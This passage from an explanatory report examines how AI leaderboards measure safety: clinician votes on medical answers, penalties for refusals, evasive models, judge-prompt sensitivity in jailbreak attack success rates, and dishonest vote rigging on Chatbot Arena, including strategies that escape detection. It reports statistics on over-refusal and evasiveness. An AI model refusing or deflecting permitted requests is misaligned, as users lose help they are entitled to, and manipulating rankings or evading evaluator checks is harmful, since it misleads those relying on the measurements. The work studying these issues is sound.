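| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they voted for the less harmful answer 93% of the time. Most of the "no better" votes are ties, as expected when both answers are safe. The clinician then has to choose on other grounds, which does no harm. The 19.8% of votes in which the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion are more informative.

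The 93% may be too high, because the same clinician voted and rated the answers. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it well on everything. Ratings from a second clinician who hadn't voted would show how much of the agreement is real.

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features of the answers predict the votes. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each group of features and reported McFadden's pseudo-R²,

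R² = 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted regression and ℓ₀ that of a regression without features, which here amounts to a coin toss. A value of 0 means that the features don't help, and 1 means perfect prediction. The last column converts this into the probability that the regression typically (as a geometric mean) gave to the clinician's actual choice.

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
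|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing or escalating the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call the second group surface features and conclude that they outweigh safety, but the first two groups predict votes about equally well. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, while adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.14. The two groups share most of their predictive power because clear and complete answers also tend to get better safety ratings.

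In medicine, completeness is more than a surface feature. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 31 models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists and found that 76.6% of the severely harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may therefore be choosing the safer one.

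### A correlation that the published table doesn't reproduce

Elhassan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and harmlessness failure rate. If rank 1 is the most preferred model, this would mean preferred models tend to fail more often. But the correlation calculated from the 12 models in their table is about 0.06, or practically zero.

The calculation is short. Rank the models by preference and again by failure rate, starting with the lowest, and let d be the difference between a model's two places. GPT-OSS is first and twelfth, so its d² is 121. Over all 12 models the squares add up to 267.5, and Spearman's formula gives

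1 − 6 × 267.5 / (12 × (12² − 1)) = 0.06.

The thirteenth model, which the table leaves out, can't explain the discrepancy. The correlation would stay between about −0.16 and 0.27 wherever that model ranked. Assuming that the −0.64 refers to preference scores, where higher is better, instead of ranks doesn't explain the discrepancy either. The −0.64 would then mean that preferred models fail less often, the opposite of the paper's argument, and the table would still give only about −0.06.

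Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Elhassan and colleagues write that the negative association between preference and safety persists for both short and long cases, but three of the four correlations they publish are positive. For short and long answers respectively, these are 0.25 and −0.14 for harmlessness, and 0.62 and 0.01 for accuracy. They also report harmlessness failures of 22.0% on short cases and 36.9% on long ones, although no model in the main table exceeds 18.0%. The two sets of failure rates probably count different ratings, so the absolute rates should be read with caution.

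The correlation between preference and safety is 0.06, but 12 models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Without GPT-OSS, the correlation would be 0.38, with preferred models tending to be safer.

The models also answered different cases, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. The five models judged on images have the five highest accuracy failure rates, and clinicians failed 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) on accuracy. Difficulty also varies among cases without images, with harmlessness failure rates of 31.2% in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. Two equally safe models could therefore reproduce the gap at the top of the table. A model that drew 56% of its cases from pathology and the rest from reproductive health would have an expected failure rate of 18.0%,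 while one that drew 19% from pathology would have a rate of about 7.2%. Differences in cases affect preference scores less because both answers in a vote address the same case.

The data therefore don't show that clinicians prefer less safe models or ignore safety when they vote. Preference rank didn't predict the failure rate in this collection, so anyone who needs to know the failure rate has to measure it. An earlier paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, drew a similar conclusion from 18,685 votes, but it isn't independent confirmation because it used the same platform and also covered 13 models.

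### Evidence from Arena scores

Three other studies compared Arena scores with some measure of safety, and their results differ. In their collection of harmful outputs, Ma and colleagues found that models with higher Arena scores produced somewhat more harmful content (r = 0.35, p = 0.149). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The published p-values imply that the calculation included only about 18 of the 23 models, which gives a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.70 for this correlation. Arena scores correlated more strongly with the variety of harmful content (r = 0.55, p = 0.018).

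Because the collection contains only harmful outputs, neither correlation concerns how often preferred models misbehave.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to behave unsafely when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between Arena score and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest Arena scores and was among the least safe. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored high but was much safer than most of the models ranked above it.

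The best evidence that preferred models are safer comes from Wu and colleagues' study of medical cases. Their Safety score, which falls with the number and severity of a model's harmful errors, correlated with Arena score at 0.64. This leaves 59% of the variation in Safety score unexplained, and Arena score did not predict whether a model recommended all the important actions.

The type of harm may account for much of the difference. A more capable model makes fewer medical mistakes, but it can give more useful help to someone who wants to cause harm.

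### How refusals lose votes

On Arena, a model can also lose votes because it behaves safely. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons and used a classifier to find the refusals. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while normal answers won 36%. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, won 16%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with normal answers.

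Even rare refusals can matter near the top of a leaderboard. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 3% of prompts that the other answers, and scores 10% on those prompts, with ties counted as half-wins. Its overall score falls from 50% to 48.8%, which lowers its rating by about eight Elo points, more than the seven-point gap between the top two models on Arena in November 2026.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's figures don't isolate the effect of refusing, because prompts that draw refusals differ from other prompts. Kireyev instead used the fact that the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In seven of 13 combinations of model and data source, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue the conversation, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The results suggest that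 the penalty for refusing depends on the model and its users, although Kireyev measured whether users continued the conversation, not how they voted.

Users may even prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining the reason for them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

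The wording of a cautious answer also affects how people judge it. Pasch found that voters judged refusals more favorably when they were detailed or when the request was clearly sensitive. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A developer can therefore make a model more cautious and lose fewer votes than it would with flat refusals.

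Refusals can't explain the results on MOOVE, where models refused only about 1.5% of the time and refusing had almost no effect on the votes.

### Reversing votes that contradict the ratings

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted Bradley-Terry ranking. If a clinician chose answer A but rated answer B higher on either harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the vote for B. They then refit the scores, and several models changed rank.

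The word "either" lets the rule reverse a vote on accuracy alone, even when the clinician considered the rejected answer harmful. Suppose A gets +2 for harmlessness and +1 for accuracy, while B gets −1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy. The clinician sensibly chooses A, but the rule counts B as the winner because it is slightly more accurate. The rule would avoid this if it reversed a vote only when the chosen answer failed on harmlessness and the rejected one didn't.

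The rule also ignores the size of the difference, so it treats choosing a dangerous answer over a good one the same as choosing a good answer over a slightly better one. Some of the smaller contradictions may be mistakes in the ratings, which the rule turns into wins for the wrong model.

At the published rates, at most 6.1% of votes contradict one of the two ratings, so the rule can reverse only a few. If A beats B in 55 of 100 comparisons and the rule reverses six of A's wins, A drops to 49 and falls behind B. Reversals can therefore swap models with similar scores, but a model with a clear lead in preference would keep it even if it failed often. The adjusted scores are also still relative, so the top model could have any failure rate.

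### Separate rankings and minimum standards

Publishing preference and safety separately leaves the clinicians' votes unchanged. On the MOOVE figures, DeepSeek-Chat would rank third for preference and first for harmlessness, while GPT-OSS would rank first for preference and last for harmlessness. Readers could then decide how much popularity to give up for a lower failure rate. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's model-comparison site, partly takes this approach by presenting the site's leaderboard as a record of relative preference, not a formal benchmark.

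Separate scores can also expose trade-offs within safety. Wu and colleagues originally published three scores: Safety, Completeness (whether a model recommends all the important actions) and Restraint (whether it avoids actions of doubtful value). o3-mini came first for Restraint and last for Completeness. A later version uses a single main score in which a severe harm counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave stable rankings, so the weights may not reflect how much worse a severe harm is for a patient.

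With separate rankings, many readers will look only at the first. A minimum standard avoids this problem by excluding every model whose failure rate exceeds a limit and ranking the rest by preference. With a limit of 10% for harmlessness failures, GPT-OSS would be excluded however many votes it received, and four of the 12 models would remain, in the order Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat, MedGemma and Llama 3.3 70B.

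For a company choosing a medical model, a safety limit is more suitable than an adjusted score, because extra popularity doesn't compensate for harmful advice. But where the limit is set can determine which model is chosen.

| Highest harmlessness failure rate allowed | Models remaining | Most preferred model remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 15% | 7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 16% | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
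| 18% | 12 | GPT-OSS 120B |

The evaluator should therefore set the limit before seeing the results, test all the models on the same cases and allow for sampling error. MedGemma's 9.2% is under the 10% limit, but it would take about 5,000 independent ratings to bring the upper end of its 95% interval below 10%, compared with about 280 for a model at 7%.

A model can also meet an overall limit while failing often in one specialty. In pathology, 38.2% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health, so a hospital would want a separate limit for each specialty where it plans to use the model. Small samples make such limits difficult to apply. None of the 41 answers in general surgery failed, but the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

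Like a harmfulness ranking, a minimum standard should account for refusals of harmless requests. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents trained ten language models and people rated the results. The model trained by an agent called Step had the lowest risk on one safety test, but it refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for a reference model from NVIDIA. In medicine, the standard can also count omissions as harm. When Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary model that only offered reassurance, it made 29 severely harmful errors across the 100 cases, about twice as many as the best real models.

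Whether a model passes also depends on the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scoring method from each, and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did, and the ranks of models in the middle shifted substantially with the choice of benchmark. Those models are often the closest to a passing limit, so a published standard has to name the prompts, the scoring method and the version of each.

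## The criterion: what the judge is asked to decide

Anthropic measured the harmlessness of three of its models in two ways and got conflicting results (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*). It had trained one model with a list of written rules about harm and the other two with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". One of those two received no data on helpfulness at this stage of training and became evasive. When a user asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it typically recommended consulting experts in ethics and philosophy.

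The first measure was an Elo score for harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic had told them to penalize evasive replies when both replies were harmless. The evasive model's score fell late in training. The second measure, the absolute harmfulness score, came from a language model trained to predict how people rate whole conversations, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (high harm). The evasive model was the most harmless of the three by that measure.

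The prompts differed too, since the crowdworkers wrote their own and the absolute score used 64 fixed ones. Kundu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the discrepancy to evasiveness. A rule that favors less evasive replies can have a large effect when harmful replies are rare. Suppose model E gives harmful replies to 1% of adversarial prompts and evasive replies to most of the others. Model G gives harmful replies to 3% but explains its refusals. If their failures are independent, both models are harmless in 96% of comparisons. If the judge has to prefer the less evasive reply in those cases, and picks G's 70% of the time, G wins 68% of all comparisons and leads by 133 Elo points for "harmlessness". If the judge instead records a tie whenever both replies are harmless, and ties count as half-wins, E leads by 7 points.

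Penalizing evasive answers makes sense when the comparisons guide training, because a model that deflects every question is of little use. But the resulting score mostly measures how well the models handle requests that neither answers harmfully, so "harmlessness" is a misleading name for it.

### Comparisons without a definition of harm

When Anthropic collected its red-teaming comparisons in 2022, the workers had neither a rule about evasiveness nor a definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the results in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). The workers' attempts to provoke harm ranged from questions about violent crimes to one about what to write in alphabet soup. The auditors also read a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations that workers had chosen as the less harmful of two.

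| Content of the conversation chosen as less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| The model fails to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| The model's reply is harmful, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

These shares depend on what the auditors consider acceptable, and another team might have divided the conversations differently. But when both replies are harmful, workers have to choose a harmful one. Anyone who uses the chosen replies as examples of good behaviour, as developers did when they trained more than 200 models on the full dataset, assumes that a reply is good because workers preferred it to the other one.

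The second row shows why Anthropic might have wanted a rule about evasiveness. A reply that only asks the user for clarification is a safe choice under the 2022 instructions, but under the 2023 rule it should lose to any harmless reply that addresses the request.

Many papers on adversarial prompts still don't define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers from major conferences and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model that did the scoring. In many of these studies, the criterion is therefore whatever an existing classifier or judge prompt measures.

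### One set of outputs, eight evaluators

Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of evaluator affects the measured attack success rate. They collected 520 responses to harmful requests from each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under adversarial conditions. Eight evaluators scored all 1,040 responses. One searched for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were judge prompts for GPT-4o. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

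All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, judging 918 to be unsuccessful attacks and 10 to be successful. The 112 responses they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successes. When successful attacks are rare, a few borderline responses can determine how two models compare.

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Model that looks more vulnerable |
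|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-3 |

The two models scored within a percentage point of each other on the other six evaluators. The HarmBench difference could be due to chance, because it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The OpenAI Moderation difference remained significant.

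The two reversals had different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had labelled as successes, and 14 of these were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. The classifier counts only unambiguous instances of the requested behaviour, so a stricter criterion may explain at least part of the disagreement. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had not counted, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Flagging these refusals is an error under any sensible definition of harm. OpenAI Moderation scores the response without the request, and the mention of a bomb can trigger a flag.

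Wan and colleagues trace many of the other disagreements to evaluators' tendency to merge two questions, whether the model did what the request asked (compliance) and whether the output could cause harm (consequence). For example, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The model complied, but few readers would believe the story. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the judge prompts treated it as parody.

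The human labels also follow a particular criterion. For weapons and hacking, the annotator counted any response that supplied steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, but for fake news required a plausible harmful consequence. The paper's first author alone applied these rules, so the labels are a clearly stated reference point rather than the correct answer. A judge prompt with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict agreed most with the labels, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and OpenAI Moderation agreed least, at 0.21.

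### The wording of the judge's instructions

Even when evaluators agree on a definition of harm, the way they phrase the judge's instructions can change the result. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in question. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to judge the same responses by six models to 400 requests.

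DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% with one judge prompt and 37.5% with another, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this gap came from wording rather than deliberate differences in design. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or role shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points. For example, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave higher harmful rates than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

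The order of the models was more stable than their rates. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings from two prompts was 0.89, so the two rankings differed on about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 consistently ranked as the least safe and MiniMax M2 almost always as the safest, while the models between them changed places. When Zhang resampled the requests at random, in 84% of the samples GLM-5 ranked as safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under at least one prompt and less safe under another.

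Across the 12 judge prompts, the average harmful rate for the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a shift of about 12 points. Copyright seems to account for most of it. The harmful rate for requests about copyrighted text varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the total, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The wording therefore mattered most where people could reasonably disagree about whether a response, such as a close paraphrase of a song, is harmful. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so the experiment can't identify the most accurate prompt.

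Differences between scoring methods can be even larger. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five. The table, which comes from that paper, shows how the five methods judged the same responses by 13 models to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scoring method | What counts against the response | Share judged unsafe |
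|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It answers specifically and convincingly | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies, against a written policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

The rows differ in judge model as well as criterion, and ForbiddenQuestions uses an old and fairly weak judge. Across the whole study, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when the scoring method changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. The scoring method mattered more than the prompts for eight of the 13 models, which the paper calls suggestive evidence.

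Agreement between benchmarks on the models' order also varied with the type of harm. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks was about 0.85 for fraud and adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with rankings on other harms, so a benchmark's privacy ranking predicts its own rankings on other harms better, on average, than another benchmark's privacy ranking.

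None of the six models in Zhang's experiment gave a harmful response to any of the 25 harassment requests. Changing the judge prompt therefore made no difference in that category, because there were no harmful responses to distinguish from harmless ones. This doesn't contradict the result for harassment.

### What carries over to pairwise judging

Wan and colleagues, Zhang and the crossed study all scored each output separately instead of asking a judge to compare two, so their figures don't apply directly to pairwise rankings.

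A criterion for single outputs must define both what makes one output worse than another and where harm begins, while a pairwise comparison needs only the first. Suppose two outputs have severities of 2 and 6 on a ten-point scale. A cutoff of 5 counts one as harmful, a cutoff of 7 counts neither, and a cutoff of 1 counts both, but a pairwise judge picks the second as worse regardless of the cutoff. Much of the variation in the single-output studies may come from such differences in strictness. In one of Wan and colleagues' tests, the same scores from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. A pairwise comparison has no cutoff, so this difference would not arise.

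Strictness still matters when the judge can declare a tie, because the judge must decide whether two outputs are both harmless enough to count as equal. Strictness can also change how models rank by failure rate, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid. If model A gives many mildly harmful responses and model B gives a few severe ones, A looks worse with a low cutoff for harm and B looks worse with a high one.

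Judges who disagree about what makes an output worse can still choose differently in a pairwise comparison. Suppose a user asks for a fake news story. One model writes it but makes it obviously absurd, and another declines but mentions a believable false claim. A judge who compares compliance will call the first output more harmful, while one who compares consequences will choose the second.

An evaluator's errors also carry over into the ranking if they affect one model more than another. Suppose a pairwise judge picks whichever output the HarmBench classifier would flag, and declares a tie if it would flag both or neither. If the flags are independent and the ranking excludes ties, Llama-2 would be rated about 150 Elo points more harmful than Llama-3. A judge that behaved like OpenAI Moderation would instead rate Llama-2 about 145 points less harmful than Llama-3. With 520 prompts, the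 margins of error on these gaps are about 130 and 100 points, respectively.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested different criteria in pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged pairs of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The usual instructions listed several qualities to consider, including helpfulness, relevance and creativity. An alternative version put accuracy first, even if the less accurate answer was more helpful.

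The new criterion changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 26.9% of prompts. But running the usual instructions again changed 21.2%, so Yorke subtracted the average disagreement between unchanged runs and attributed 6.7 percentage points to the new instructions. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so GPT-4.1 mini's overall score fell by only 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 100, well within the margin of error.

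Changing the criterion doesn't always change the ranking. On coding and mathematics prompts, the more accurate answer is usually also the more helpful one, so judging by accuracy or by helpfulness should produce similar rankings. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often, so switching between them is more likely to change the ranking.

The criterion can also affect how many comparisons have a winner. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), people talked to models and then compared them on several dimensions. Ties made up 10% of the verdicts on the overall winner and 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. The paper suggests that the models may have become similarly safe, or that safety is hard to judge in an ordinary conversation. The second explanation would be a reason to use adversarial prompts for a safety ranking.

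### What a written standard has to settle

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing, and the rates must measure them accurately. One study they examined fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but it used the best of 392 responses per request for the first method and a single response for the second. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

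Pairwise comparisons meet part of the first condition by design, because both models answer the same prompt and the same judge sees both outputs. The evaluator still has to state what the judge is comparing. For a harmfulness ranking, that means a written definition of harm that covers both the types of harm and their severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

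The definition should also specify how to weigh a model's compliance and the consequences of its response for each type of harm. If wrong instructions for making a weapon count as harmful, the criterion measures the model's willingness to help. Otherwise it measures the danger of the result, and a less capable model will look safer because its instructions are more likely to fail. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about the danger, while a researcher testing safety training may care more about willingness.

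Splitting the judgment into smaller questions may make a definition easier to apply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods of deciding whether a response fulfils a harmful request, using the same judge model for the five that need one. The best method, JADES, divides each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in another. JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict, matched 85.5% in the second dataset, and more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The first dataset came from the team that built JADES, but JADES also did best on the second, which came from the team behind a rival method. Wording still matters, however, since prompts that split a response into claims were also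 very sensitive to rephrasing in Zhang's experiment.

The criterion needs a rule for refusals. The simplest rule treats all refusals as equally harmless, whatever their tone, and leaves evasiveness to a separate helpfulness ranking. An evaluator who wants to penalize evasiveness in the harmlessness ranking should say so, because that rule can change which model ranks first, as with models E and G.

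The standard should also separate ties between harmless outputs from ties between equally harmful ones. *TencentLLMEval* (2023) did something similar for quality, with the labels "same good" and "same bad". Like Arena's "both are bad" button, such labels give the reader some absolute information.

Other evaluators can't repeat a ranking without the judge prompt, the model version, the settings and the rules for combining verdicts. In one of Yorke's tests, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for only a verdict, without reasoning first. That prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Software such as *Autorubric* (2026) can record the rubric and judge settings in a form that others can inspect and reuse. Even with everything published, verdicts can differ, as they did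 between Yorke's reruns with the same model version and the least random setting.

Finally, the evaluator should check the judge against human labels, separately for each model. Suppose a judge catches a share h of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful output is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

hα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal overall accuracy isn't enough. In their example, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both produce harmful output half the time, but reports average rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if, for instance, h and f are 90% and 30% for the first model and 76% and 16% for the second.

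When harmful outputs are rare, false alarms matter most. If two models each produce harmful outputs 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of them, false-alarm rates of 1% for the first model and 3% for the second give reported rates of 1.9% and 3.9%. The second model then looks about twice as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one but rarely made that error with other models.

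For pairwise judges, the check should also separate close pairs from easy ones. Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the usual tests of judges mostly reflect inconsistency between closely ranked items, where mistakes do little damage to the overall ranking. Errors on pairs that are far apart in the ranking matter much more, so an agreement rate of 80% is less worrying if nearly all the disagreements concern close pairs.

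### One shared standard or several

The main argument for a shared standard is that it would make results from different evaluators comparable. It would also make it harder for developers to choose a favourable criterion. If a regulator set a maximum harmful-response rate of 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass with three of Zhang's 12 prompts and fail with the other nine. A developer could use one of the three without breaking any rule or changing the definition of harm.

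A shared standard would also save work. Mu points out that research teams usually validate their evaluators independently and on different data, which duplicates effort and makes the results hard to compare. If teams agreed on one method, they could pool their human labels and learn much more about which kinds of outputs that method fails on.

The strongest objection to a uniform criterion is that the criterion itself can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Every evaluator could apply it perfectly and get the same useless result. More realistic mistakes are harder to notice. If everyone had used the HarmBench classifier on Wan and colleagues' responses, they would all have found Llama-3 less vulnerable than Llama-2. Repeating the test would have seemed to confirm this, even though the classifier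 missed most of Llama-3's labelled successes.

The choice of prompts can introduce the same kind of error. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one collection of supposedly harmful requests and found ordinary questions among them, such as how to use adult dating apps. The collection also had ten prompts about political activities, but they judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A model that answered the other nine could look unsafe under a standard based on those prompts.

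A single criterion can also hide legitimate disagreement. In *TencentLLMEval*, agreement in the human evaluation was 0.81 for reasoning tasks but 0.60 for safety. Some of this gap may come from careless judgments, but people also differ about which jokes are hateful and when political persuasion becomes manipulation. A written definition can make judges more consistent by deciding such cases for them. The published ranking will then look more certain, even though users disagree as much as before.

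Official guidance has so far standardized how tests are run more than what judges are asked to decide. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network whose members include nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators who use automated tests. The document recommends defining what a test measures before running it, and using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It also recommends checking LLM judges against people on a representative sample and recording model versions and settings. It advises evaluators who refine their prompts to do so on different data from those used for the final results.

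The document leaves adversarial testing out of its scope, so it doesn't define harm for red-teaming comparisons. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score. For example, a check for refusal phrases is easy to run and repeatable, but it can't distinguish a joke from dangerous advice.

The United States has taken a similar approach. NIST introduced a draft set of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and asked for comments on a second draft in August. The second draft helps organizations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

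If researchers reported results in a shared format but chose their own criteria, they would keep most of the benefits of a standard and be less likely to all make the same mistake. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* proposes minimum requirements for evidence, such as validated judges and versioned protocols, but no single compulsory benchmark. For harms on which benchmarks disagree, such as privacy, it recommends additional calibration, several scoring methods or human review. Wan and colleagues likewise suggest reporting results from more than one evaluator when comparing models.

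The evaluator should ask the judge to compare the same outputs under two or more written criteria, fit a ranking to each set of verdicts and publish the rankings side by side. The evaluator should also run each criterion twice to measure how much the order changes when the criterion stays the same. When Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini on a leaderboard of 28 models, three runs with identical instructions ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th. An evaluator who had changed the criterion between the first two runs, without repeating either, could have attributed the four-place rise to the new criterion.

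## Manipulation of the ranking itself

Careless judges and vague criteria can distort a ranking unintentionally, but developers also have a reason to influence it deliberately, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. They could add dishonest votes, write answers that exploit an LLM judge, or control which models and scores the public sees.

### Dishonest votes

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured how far dishonest votes could move a model in the rankings. They warned the site in September 2024 and ran their tests on a copy of its public records, about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard. With 20,000 dishonest votes, equal to about 1.3% of the votes in their starting data, their two best strategies raised a model by about ten places on average, and simpler ones raised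 it by four. In some cases, a few hundred votes improved a model's rank.

The ten-place gain assumes ideal conditions for the attacker. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the best strategy gained an average of five places and the second best gained three. Ten places may also be a small change in score, since neighbours on a long leaderboard can be only a few points apart. But adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

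Min and colleagues report that *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) put the number of votes needed to gain a single place at more than 10,000 for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The best strategies in the later simulations needed only about 2,000 votes per place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues then improved on those strategies in tests on smaller data sets, reducing the average number of votes needed to move a model past a chosen rank from 92 to about 74.

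These numbers are much larger than the two or three votes that can change the leader of a nearly tied ranking, because an ordinary voter can't alter old votes or choose which models to compare. In November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard gained about 12,500 votes a day, so 20,000 dishonest votes would equal more than a day and a half of voting. An attacker would have to spread them out to avoid an obvious jump in votes.

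Min and colleagues also tested defences. Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same verdict removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A statistical test for unusual voters caught some of the other strategies, but a slightly adjusted version of one of the best strategies escaped detection about 80% of the time and kept more than 85% of the original gain.

Another defence discards surprising votes. When the filter removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the gain fell from about ten places to six or seven, and the number of votes needed per place rose to about 3,000. But the filter also removes honest votes. If a favourite should win 75% of its contests with an underdog, honest voters will choose the underdog a quarter of the time. The filter discards all of those votes, so the favourite appears to win every contest between the two.

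In May 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, said its protections included bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before new scores appear. In September 2025, it added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The rankings barely changed when Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026. This suggests that the votes the filters catch had little influence, but the filters may still miss some dishonest votes.

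### Worthless answers and LLM judges

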